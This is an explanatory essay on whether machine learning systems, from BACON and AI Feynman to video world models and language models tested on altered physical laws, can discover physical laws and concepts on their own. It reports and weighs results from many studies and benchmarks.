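Computer scientists have written programs that do output equations since the 1970s. One of the first was BACON, by Pat Langley, which he later developed with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It looked for combinations of quantities that stay constant, using simple rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON tried their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it tried their product. With modern figures for a planet's distance from the sun, D, in astronomical units and its period, P, in years, the search runs like this:

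| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON takes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states. BACON needed only three steps because somebody had already chosen the two relevant columns of data. The distances also presuppose that the planets orbit the sun.

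In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) compare such searches to Kepler's work on Mars, which took him four years and about 40 failed attempts. Their program, also called AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. It simplifies a problem before searching. For gravity, it began with a table of nine variables: the gravitational constant G, the two masses, and three coordinates for each body. It reduced these to six by matching physical units. It then fitted a neural network to the data and used it to detect that some coordinates mattered only through their differences and that the masses could be separated from the other variables. Fitting simple polynomials was then enough to find the equation.

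However, the table also listed the force for every row. Kepler had no such column, since nobody can observe a force directly by looking at the sky, and Newton first had to form a precise concept of force. The program started with that concept, the masses, the constant and all the units.

*Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) reports that other researchers have since used the program, with some physical assumptions built in, to recover the orbit of Mars from Kepler's Rudolphine Tables. It adds that such methods still depend on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates. Kepler calculated the Rudolphine Tables from his own theory of elliptical orbits, so the data already contained the ellipse.

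Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues came closer to Newton's problem in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They gave their network 30 years of positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons), but not the force, the masses or G. The network worked in three steps.

1. For each pair of bodies, it calculated an interaction from their relative position.
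2. It added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number belonging to that body.
3. Training adjusted the network and these numbers until the results matched the bodies' accelerations.

The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the part that calculated the interactions. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas. The adjustable numbers turned out to be the masses, with an average error of about 9 per cent, which fell to 1.6 per cent when the researchers re-estimated them using the formula. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. Masses were hardest to estimate for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus. Vafa's network could not have learned its planets' masses for the same reason.

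Lemos and colleagues state what they built in. Dividing the force by the adjustable number applies Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. The network also made the forces between each pair of bodies equal and opposite, which is his third law. The researchers rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and they chose coordinates that separate distance from direction. The program therefore had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance. The data came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates positions by fitting equations of gravity to observations. These data are realistic, but raw telescope observations would have been a harder test.

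### Programs that also propose concepts

Newer systems are designed to form concepts such as mass themselves. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave their program 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. Its inputs were object types, positions, spring lengths and time, which it could combine using arithmetic and differentiation. On average it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

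The program AI-Newton defined a ball's gravitational mass by how far the ball stretches a hanging spring. In other runs it defined inertial mass by the rate at which the ball bounces on a spring. It found that the two masses always agree, which is the starting point for Einstein's equivalence principle. AI-Newton also found that colliding balls conserve kinetic energy, the energy of motion. When this law failed for balls attached to springs, the program extended it by adding a term for the energy stored in the spring.

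This is a modest form of abduction, since the program introduces a new quantity to explain why an old law fails. But Newton's equations generated all the data, and Fang and colleagues had provided a template for properties of an object that stay the same in every experiment, which mass fits exactly. They had also programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant or equal zero, and set time limits that steered it to the simpler experiments first.

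In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) used a neural network to look for concepts and equations at once. In one example, the data were the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth, simulated at weekly intervals over the length of Copernicus's life. The network had to compress them into a few numbers that change according to a differential equation. It needed only two. Each changed at a constant rate and was a mixture of the angular positions of the earth and Mars around the sun. In another example, about gravity, the network found mixtures of a body's distance and speed.

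The researchers had assumed that the concepts obey differential equations. They also simulated both planets moving in perfect circles at constant speed, which matches Copernicus's picture better than Mars's real orbit. They recognised the network's numbers as angles round the sun by comparing them with known angles. If the theory were unknown, someone would have to work out what the numbers meant.

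### What prediction rewards

Sutskever's claim that predicting a token well means understanding the reality behind it is too strong for these orbits. Vafa's network predicted them very accurately but could not give the forces. Yet the long-context networks in the reply did represent the ellipses behind the positions. They learned these without labels, because the ellipses helped with prediction. Together, the two papers suggest that training a network to predict leads it towards whatever description is sufficient for its predictions, within the limits of its design.

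An ellipse is sufficient to describe the orbit of one planet around one star. Newton's law has an advantage only where the ellipse fails, as when planets noticeably disturb one another, or where one theory has to cover pendulums and tides as well. Neither group trained its networks on such cases, so nothing in the training favored forces over ellipses. Similarly, in 1905 Lorentz's theory and Einstein's made the same predictions about every measurement then possible. A better test would be to train a network with a long context on systems where planets pull strongly on one another, then look for forces in the network. If they appeared, varied data could replace the researchers' choice of context, which led the network to forces in the Stanford experiment.

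Human writing is varied in this way, covering falling objects, orbits, tides and machines. A single law that helps predict all those passages would help a text model far more than it could help a network trained only on ellipses. A text model can also write out a calculation in steps, while the orbit network had to produce each force directly. These are good reasons not to treat a 109-million-parameter network trained on coordinates as a small-scale version of a language model.

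Text is a harder source in other ways. Two of the three changes that helped with orbits are not available to a language model in the same form, because it cannot replace its tokens with smooth coordinates or follow a paragraph from only the last two words. The experiments with o3 and its competitors also show that having a law in the training text does not guarantee that a model will use it. A modern model that does apply Newton's law correctly may simply have learned it from that text, so researchers also test language models on altered laws that no textbook contains.

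## Video models: whether sensory data teaches physical laws

A network trained only on video must learn any physical law it follows from the videos. If sensory grounding overcomes the limits of text, such a network should extrapolate better than one trained on text. The evidence so far gives this prediction little support. Networks trained from scratch on simulated video failed outside their training range even when predicting the motion of a ball at constant speed. Large video models with broad earlier training have extended the law of the pendulum slightly beyond their examples. The most useful comparison would test text-only models and multimodal ones (trained on text together with images or video) on the same physical problems outside their training range, but nobody appears to have published one.

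### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on videos of a simulated two-dimensional world. These models generate video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In the first experiments, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball with some sideways speed fell under gravity. Each model received the first three frames of a new video, enough to work out how fast a ball was moving, and generated the rest.

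The researchers measured each ball's velocity in the generated frames and averaged the differences from the correct velocity. For a ball at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 on new cases inside the training range. Even the correct videos had an error of 0.010, because reading positions from pixels is slightly inexact. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the range.

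*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the errors of the same network after training on different amounts of data:

| Training videos | Constant speed, inside range | Constant speed, outside | Collision, inside range | Collision, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| 300,000 | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.016 | 0.173 |
| 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.015 | 0.161 |

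Training on a hundred times more data made predictions of constant-speed motion worse outside the training range. Predictions of collisions improved, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that more data does not help is slightly too strong. But the error for collisions outside the range was still about ten times the error inside it, and a smaller network did not improve steadily.

The networks did much better on new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and collided. Of the 70 possible combinations of four types, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the generated videos physically implausible when the network had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent after 30 and 10 per cent after 60. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so training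 on more combinations also meant training on more videos, and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks handle unfamiliar cases by imitating the closest training case. When the training videos contained only speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, the speed of a ball that started in between tended to drift towards one of those ranges. When the training videos showed balls moving in both directions at speeds of 2.5 to 4, the network sometimes made a slower ball that was moving right turn round after the third frame. The researchers found that colour counts most in determining which training case is closest, followed by size, speed and shape. A network that had seen only red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases.

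The training videos fit two rules equally well. Either a ball keeps whatever speed it has, or it moves at one of the speeds in the videos. The networks' inductive bias favoured something like the second. But the networks had trained only on a few simulated shapes, while a person who predicts the ball correctly has watched many other things move. A fairer test of sensory grounding would start with a model trained on a wide variety of real video.

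### Lamps in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology further trained six large video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and a picture of the lamp, and had to generate the lamp's swing. The training did not reward them for obeying an equation.

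A lamp on a rigid rod is a pendulum, and the time it takes to swing forth and back is approximately

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

where L is its effective length, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians. The first part makes long lamps swing slowly. The second makes wide swings slower than narrow ones, by about 7 per cent at 60 degrees compared with 10.

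The training lamps had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, so their periods for small swings ranged from 1.81 to 2.47 seconds. The researchers then tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, whose periods should be 1.68 and 2.66 seconds. A model that copied the nearest training lamp would swing the short one too slowly and be half a swing behind by the end of a 12-second video. Three of the models, including Wan, the most accurate, produced periods beyond the training range in the right direction every time. Wan's typical error in the implied length was at most 6.3 per cent, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away. Wan's swings matched the length shown in the picture, even when the researchers supplied a false number.

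Five of the six models also reproduced the slower wide swings if they were first given two seconds of the lamp's motion. This effect contributed less than 1 per cent of the movement in the training videos, measured by squared distance. To check that the models were not just continuing the rhythm in those two seconds, Li and colleagues gave them two seconds of a false swing whose period did not depend on its width. The models still generated wide swings that took longer than narrow ones, with only a slightly smaller effect. But some training videos contained wide swings, so this is better evidence that the models learned a rare effect than that they extrapolated.

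Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan usually generated the right kind of swing. Two of the other models left the lamp motionless at that angle in all 40 attempts. Li and colleagues argue that these models had learned the law but could not infer the lamp's state of motion from an unfamiliar pose. Their explanation fits the finding that the same models generated a correct swing when shown the lamp already moving. Sudden impacts were harder to learn. When the researchers also trained a version of Wan on a rocking block, the block lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost when it hit the floor.

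For comparison, the researchers trained two networks from scratch on the same lamp videos. These networks made errors about half as large as Wan's on cases resembling the training data, but they handled lengths beyond the training range correctly in at most 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. Every training video showed one lamp, and when the picture contained three, the networks merged them into one. These results match Kang and colleagues' and suggest that Wan did better because of its broad earlier training. The networks trained from scratch were also much smaller in total, so size may explain part of the difference.

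This is the best evidence that a model can learn a physical law from video and apply it outside the range of its examples. The extension beyond that range is modest, and the large models accept text prompts, so their earlier training was not purely visual. That training was not enough by itself, since none of the six models produced a normal swing in 60 test cases before the researchers showed it the simulated lamps.

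The researchers also programmed the long lamps and fast balls to obey the same equations as the training examples. A learner passes these tests by extending a rule, whereas Einstein had to replace the ordinary rule for adding velocities.

### Generated video of everyday scenes

Testers have less control over commercial video generators, which train on enormous collections of clips. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, introduced Physics-IQ, a test in which a model continues a video of an event involving fluids, light, solid objects, magnetism or heat. They concluded that a model may be able to acquire some physical principles from observation alone, but that large problems remain.

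*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) evaluates video generators by measurement in 40 controlled tasks, rather than by overall judgement. For example, Snell's law determines how much light bends when it enters water. A beam that arrives at 45 degrees from the vertical should continue at about 32 degrees, and a tester can measure whether it does in the generated video. Eight video generators often produced smooth, coherent motion that failed such tests, and results varied greatly between areas of physics.

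Neither benchmark measures extrapolation, because testers cannot search a developer's training clips for similar events. A model that correctly continues a video of a spilled drink may have seen thousands of spilled drinks. The text prompt can also reveal the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because of what the model has learned about falling or because the prompt mentioned it. Kang and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own networks and using no text prompts.

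### Predicting the results of actions

Watching is only one form of grounding, and advocates of world models often put more weight on acting. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system based on the architecture that LeCun proposes as an alternative to language models. The system converts each video frame into a list of features and learns to predict the features of missing or future frames rather than their pixels, so it doesn't have to predict unimportant details such as the movement of every leaf. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm so that it could predict the effects of movements.

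To move an object, the system receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the features that each of many sequences of movements would lead to and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, then the system plans again. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning each action takes about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates pixels.

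The robot data were essential for planning, since a system has to predict what its movements will do before it can choose between them. The developers tested generalisation by using rooms and a robot arm that were absent from the robot recordings. But the tasks involved grasping and moving ordinary objects, and did not test whether the predictions hold for unfamiliar weights, speeds or forces. A successor, *RoboJEPA* (2026), keeps the part that turns video into features and trains the predictor on a much larger collection of robot recordings. Its developers warn that the two systems are not directly comparable, so even a large improvement would not show how much the additional robot data contributed.

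Interactive generators let a user act inside the video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, creates each frame in response to the user's commands. Zahavy proposed that systems like it could eventually supply the physical simulation he thinks language models lack. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) gave several such generators the same starting pictures and commands. Genie 3 ranked first for physics and memory in first-person scenes but eighth for carrying out the commands, and these rankings don't show how accurately it simulates physics.

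*WMEval* (2026) compared interactive video generators with physics simulations. One measure was whether things in the generated video moved in the same direction as in the simulation, with 1 as a perfect score. Google's Project Genie scored 0.98 in the BeamDomino scene and 0.71 in the BallRoller scene. Google does not publish a list of Genie's training videos, so these results cannot show whether either scene was outside the training range.

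A more demanding test checks whether videos generated from the same starting point, but with different actions, fit a single set of physical properties. *OneWorld* (2026) uses this test, and notes that most existing tests examine one generated future at a time. Suppose a user pushes a box gently in one video and hard in another. Each video may look plausible, yet the box may respond like a 1-kilogram object in the first and a 3-kilogram object in the second. A system with a coherent world model should pass the test, because the mass of the box does not depend on how hard the user pushes it.

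Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, measured how much additional data about actions helps. Their models received four frames from a moving robot and an instruction, such as a distance and a turn, and predicted the next view. All the models trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation. Adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation helped moderately, but adding the same amount of ordinary video instead helped more, and adding text also helped. In a related experiment with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, the models did almost as well when navigation made up 1 per cent of the data as when it made up much more.

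For this task, a model needed some examples of actions but learned most of what it used from other data. Navigation mainly requires knowing how a scene looks from another position, so the result may not carry over to forces and collisions. The models also learned from recordings of movements they had not chosen, so their training did not include choosing which experiment to run next, the kind of "active experimentation" that Hassabis thinks scientific taste requires.

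### Text with and without pictures

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of sensory grounding. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on 325 billion tokens each. One model in each pair received text and images. The other received the same text, with a blank placeholder wherever the first had part of an image. Both were then tested with text alone, so any advantage of the first model had to come from what it had learned from the images.

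The blank placeholders are an important control. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that training a multimodal model on physics problems can improve its score even when the training images contain no useful information. If illustrated problems are added to only one model's training, any improvement could therefore come from the extra practice rather than from the images.

Training with pictures made almost no difference to how well Wu and colleagues' models predicted ordinary text. On 15 tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model trained with pictures scored 44.25 per cent, and the same-sized model trained without them scored 39.87 per cent. Increasing model size from the smallest to the largest raised scores by far more, about 29 percentage points with pictures and 25 without. The advantage of pictures also varied irregularly with size. It was 3.6 points for one of the smaller models but about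 1.2 for two larger ones. Each condition had only one training run at each size.

The advantage was most consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning. In one test, a model had to list moves that would stack blocks in a required order. Of 385 problems with five to twelve blocks, the largest model with pictures solved 64 and its partner solved 50. For everyday physical knowledge, the average difference over training was close to zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that models can also answer such questions using verbal rules and facts.

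Text-only models may already have some spatial structure before visual training. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared multimodal models with the language models they were built from. Visual training sometimes introduced internal patterns that the models used for spatial problems stated in words, and sometimes strengthened patterns that the language model already had.

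Comparisons between finished commercial models are less informative, because the models differ in much more than access to images. In *PhyX* (2025), a set of illustrated physics problems, the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.2 per cent when given written descriptions of the pictures, while OpenAI's o4-mini, which accepts images, scored 45.8. The descriptions evidently contained enough information to solve many of the problems. But someone had to write them, and deciding what matters in a scene may have been part of the difficulty.

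None of these comparisons tests physical laws outside the range of the training data. Researchers could run such a test by training two language models on the same text, adding video of objects moving at limited speeds to one model's training, and asking both in words what happens at higher speeds. They would have to remove the relevant equations from the text, or both models could recall the answer.

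The closest existing comparison between text and video uses Kang and colleagues' videos of moving balls. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* describes a method in which a language model helps predict a video by writing a program for the motion. With 10 or 100 training videos, the method predicted balls at unfamiliar speeds better than the networks trained on 3 million. A program that moves a ball the same distance in every frame works at any speed. The language model had an unfair advantage, because its training text included the law that moving bodies keep their speed, which people took centuries to find. Networks trained on sensory data alone have not yet learned to apply even a law this simple reliably in new conditions.

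## Tests with unfamiliar rules

Historical-cutoff models are one way to stop a machine from simply recalling relativity, but they are small and their data are scarce. Testing a full-sized modern model requires changing the question. Testers can restate a known problem without its familiar terms, alter a known law, or build an environment whose rules no text describes. By late 2026 the best models could work out many such rules, including those of games that come without instructions. They did much worse when they had to discover which law of a simulated room was unusual.

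### Known problems without their technical terms

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could solve research problems from what they had learned in training, without searching. An early conference abstract for the paper describes restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without specialist vocabulary, but famous discoveries are hard to disguise. For example, most physicists would think of Einstein if they read a puzzle about travellers who all measure the same speed for a ripple, however fast they move, and most models would probably make the same connection.

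The full study used less famous material: 1,214 papers accepted in 2025 by ICLR, a machine learning conference. Mishra and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before the submission deadline. One model reduced each paper's abstract to a statement of the problem, leaving out the solution. Another received only that statement and proposed a method. It could criticize and revise its proposal up to 20 times before a different model accepted or rejected the proposal. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B.

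An automatic judge rated the proposals as solving more than 70 per cent of the problems, but fewer than 19 per cent matched the published solution. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence of problem-solving rather than recall. The low match rate counts against recall of these particular papers. The judge's ratings are weaker evidence that the proposals would work, because the judge only read them and was itself one of the models under test, GPT-OSS-120B.

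Twenty AI researchers also compared models' proposals with human solutions to newer problems, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose the model's proposal 73.5 per cent of the time. They too were judging descriptions, which don't show the difficulties that appear when someone tries a method. The models tended to fail when a solution required an analogy from another field.

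### One altered law, worked through

Testers can avoid most of these problems of judgement by altering a law, because they then know the exact answer. Suppose that the force between two bodies is

F = Km₁m₂/r^p

where K is a constant. Newton's law has p = 2, but in the simulated world p is 2.5. A model can choose the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force.

Changing the masses doesn't help, because the force is proportional to m₁m₂ under both laws. A reading at a single distance doesn't help either, since some value of K will fit it. The model has to compare distances. Doubling the distance divides the force by 4 under Newton's law and by 5.66 under the altered one, and any two distances give the exponent:

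p = ln(F₁/F₂)/ln(r₂/r₁)

Two readings are still not enough to show that the law is a power of the distance. A screened force, which is Newton's law multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance, can match the altered law at two points. If both forces are 100 at a distance of 1, the readings are as follows.

| Distance | Newton, 1/r² | Altered, 1/r^2.5 | Screened |
|---|---|---|---|
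| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A model that stopped measuring at a distance of 2 could not distinguish between the last two laws. A third reading would let it do so, provided its hypotheses include both.

The problem is harder if the model is given only the motions of the bodies. The period of a circular orbit grows as r^((p+1)/2), so at four times the distance it is 8 times as long under Newton's law (p = 2) and 11.3 times as long under the altered one (p = 2.5). The difference is more striking in a slightly elongated orbit. Newton showed in the *Principia* that a planet on such an orbit turns through about 360°/√(3 − p) between one closest approach to the sun and the next. This angle is 360° for p = 2, so the orbit closes, but 509° for p = 2.5, so each closest approach comes almost 150° further round than the last. One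 well-observed orbit is therefore enough to rule out Newton's law, even without the values of K or the masses.

### NewtonBench

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built *NewtonBench*, a set of 324 tasks of this kind. They changed exponents or operations in 12 physical laws, including gravity, the bending of light and radioactive decay, to make 108 altered laws. Each altered law appears in three settings. In the easiest, the model's experiments return the quantity that the law determines. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, such as an orbit, and the model has to work backwards to the law using other equations in the prompt.

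The researchers counted an answer as correct if it had the right mathematical form, whatever values it gave the constants. The percentages of correct answers for five of the 11 models were:

| Model | Easy laws, alone | Hard laws, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 4.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
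| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

The three models that don't reason at length before answering, including GPT-4.1, each scored below 10 per cent overall. The rest often found an easy law when it was presented alone, but most of them almost never found a hard one inside a complex system. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

Adding random noise at a level of 0.0001 to the simulated measurements cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by a surprising 12 to 16 per cent. If that level means one part in 10,000, it would hardly matter for the altered law of gravity above, where comparing the force at one distance and at twice that distance would still give the exponent to within about 0.0002. The model may have treated the errors as part of the law, or the more complicated formulas may have been more sensitive to them. Real measurements are always noisy,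 but *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), a later study that uses NewtonBench, ran every task without noise.

Zheng and colleagues also let the models write and run programs. This helped weak models, raising GPT-4.1's score from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6 to 40.9. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points, which is close to the variation between runs. GPT-4.1 used programs mostly for arithmetic, while GPT-5-mini, which also did slightly worse with them, used them mostly to fit formulas to its data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models stopped searching too early, once they had a formula that fitted well enough, but describe the evidence for this as correlational.

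The researchers invented the laws for the test, so no model could have copied these answers from its training text. This is good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. It is not a counterexample to the claim that deriving new theories requires grounded understanding, because the models received feedback from simulated experiments.

### Worlds described in words

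In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) did not let the models run experiments and gave them only 10 to 12 observations of an unfamiliar world, written in everyday language. In one world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pushes it and stops the instant they let go. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy bodies fall faster and smoke rises because it is in its nature to rise. In the third, Decay World, every measured quantity loses 1 per cent of its value each second.

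Each run had four stages.

1. **Induction:** the model proposes rules that explain all the observations.
2. **Formulation:** it rewrites them with definitions and limits, so that somebody else could apply them.
3. **Prediction:** it uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. **Review:** it looks for errors in its own earlier answers.

Every stage ran in a new session, so the model saw only the final text of its earlier answers. In the first stage, it was not allowed to use certain terms from modern physics, such as "energy" or "momentum", even to deny that they applied. Before the runs, Zhang registered the prompts, the criteria and his predictions in a file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Two language models judged the answers, and a person settled their disagreements.

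Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went through every world five times, for 15 runs per world. The last column counts only runs with an error in the first three stages.

| World | Passed induction | Passed formulation | Passed prediction | Passed overall | Review missed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 of 9 |
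| Decay World | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 of 15 |

To pass overall, a run had to pass the first three stages. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, its rules also had to be organised and free of repetition. Three of GPT-5.5's runs in the F = mv world failed only because their rules were badly organised.

The induction results are the most relevant to the human ceiling because the models had only text to work from. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, GPT-5.5 found acceptable rules in all ten of its runs, Claude in nine of ten, and Gemini in only two. A model can therefore work out the rules of an unfamiliar world from verbal reports, at least when the reports point clearly to them. However, F = mv is less unfamiliar than it looks, since objects pushed through very thick liquids behave similarly and physics texts discuss them.

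Some of the failures are hard to interpret. Zhang writes that Gemini reintroduced Newton's F = ma in four of its F = mv runs, yet three of those runs still predicted the new situations correctly, which would be impossible using F = ma alone. Gemini may have kept Newton's law and added a hidden resistance that makes every push produce a steady speed. That explanation fails Zhang's criteria, although it can predict the same motions. Physicists had a similar choice in 1905 between Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's interpretation of the same equations.

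In the Aristotelian world, one of the new situations was a feather in a chamber without air. Zhang counted an answer as correct only if it rejected the situation as impossible, as Aristotle would have. None of the observations mentions an empty space or implies that one cannot exist. In one run, Claude predicted that the feather would fall straight down, a reasonable inference from observations in which thicker substances slow falling bodies more. Claude failed that run because it did not know Aristotle's doctrine. Gemini made a real error when it predicted that an arrow would drop as soon as it left the bow, which contradicted an observation it had received.

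Decay World produced the clearest pattern. Of 60 numerical predictions, none gave the wrong direction of change, but 23 gave the wrong amount. Zhang finds that the models most often applied the loss of 1 per cent a second to energy and calculated everything else from that. A flywheel turning at 200 radians a second slows to about 73 after 100 seconds if its rate of rotation loses 1 per cent a second. If its energy loses 1 per cent a second instead, the rate falls only half as fast, to about 121, because energy is proportional to the square of the rate.

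This habit was less common at the induction stage than Zhang had expected. He had registered a prediction that a hidden quantity such as energy would be the most common cause of failure there, but it caused only one of the eight failures. Four runs failed because the model did not state that the same rate applied to everything.

The rule of Decay World is also ambiguous. The height to which a pendulum rises is roughly proportional to the square of its angle, so if the angle loses 1 per cent a second, the height loses nearly 2. A solver has to guess which of these measurable quantities the rule covers. The question about the size of an orbit has the same ambiguity, because the observations give no figures for orbits. But that question came up only once in each run, so it can explain at most 15 of the 23 wrong amounts. The other eight or more were about a pendulum, a hot drink or a flywheel,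 and the observations gave exact figures for cooling and spinning.

When the models reviewed their earlier answers, they missed the error in 22 of the 30 runs that contained one. This matters because a theorist who cannot see that a theory is failing has no reason to replace it. However, the review stage gave the model only its own earlier answers, not the observations, so it could check the answers for consistency but could not recheck them against the observations.

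### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests the same ability in a form closer to exploration. The foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and the choice of goals among the abilities the games require. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do to them or what completes a level. Later levels keep the same basic rules and add new ones.

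The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that people needed when they first played. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system that matches the human figure on a level gets full credit, one that needs more actions gets part of the credit, and one that doesn't finish gets none. Later levels count for more. A system that scores 60 per cent might therefore have finished nearly all of the games, but with more actions than people needed.

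When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5 per cent. In July, the foundation recorded 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave two scores for that model on the same day, 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

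A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees at each turn, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how often it can think before acting. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that the benchmark does not specify these choices. They matter a great deal in a long game because the full record may be too long for a model to handle at once. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so 300 turns produce more than a million. Suppose a player learns on the first level that touching a blue square reverses the controls. If the harness has dropped that turn by the fifth level, the player has to discover the rule again, and the extra actions count against it.

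The 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models, since the foundation uses the Standard harness for all of them. The 99.9 per cent is better evidence of what the model can do when it keeps track of its findings, as a scientist does with a notebook, though part of that success is due to the engineers who designed the memory. Even the lower score would be hard to explain if language models could not work out rules they had never read.

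*DiG-bench* (2026) includes text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings of characters instead of pictures. It did not find that people were more efficient than AI models in these versions, as they are in the originals. Part of people's advantage in the originals may therefore come from seeing shapes and positions rather than from finding rules. The comparison is rough because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature and have no exact equivalent in text.

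### Finding a law and inventing a concept

Critics can object that the testers have usually done the hardest part, which is choosing the variables. A model looking for the altered law of gravity is told that the answer involves two masses, a distance and a force, and only has to find how they combine. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench alongside tests from chemistry and genetics, describes NewtonBench as a setting in which the relevant variables are already known. Many equation-finding programs are also given the variables. A system that worked this way in 1904 might have improved the formula for Lorentz's local time without examining whether local time was actually a time.

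This is right about NewtonBench, but testers can give a model less help. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated experiments that vary how much background knowledge a model receives, to measure how much the model depends on it. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has 22 simulated worlds, including some with screened gravity or gravity with a fractional exponent, and a model has to both predict each world's behavior and explain it in words. The best models explained about half of the worlds correctly within five attempts. GPT-5.5 quickly reached excellent predictions by using flexible equations, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained the strangest worlds better. Scoring only predictions would have missed that difference, just as accurate orbit predictions hid the fact that the network Vafa's group trained had not learned Newton's law.

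*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a standard scene of a room with three movable balls, a decorative grey tile and ordinary physics, and 14 other basic scenes that each change one law. GPT-6 Astra discovered the changed law in 16.7 per cent of cases, and the other models in none. Astra's far higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with this result, because players of those games can see when a level is complete, while the rooms give no sign that there is anything left to find. The game designers also wanted newcomers to succeed, so they used rules that people can work out quickly from ideas they already have, whereas Einstein's theory required physicists to give up such an idea.

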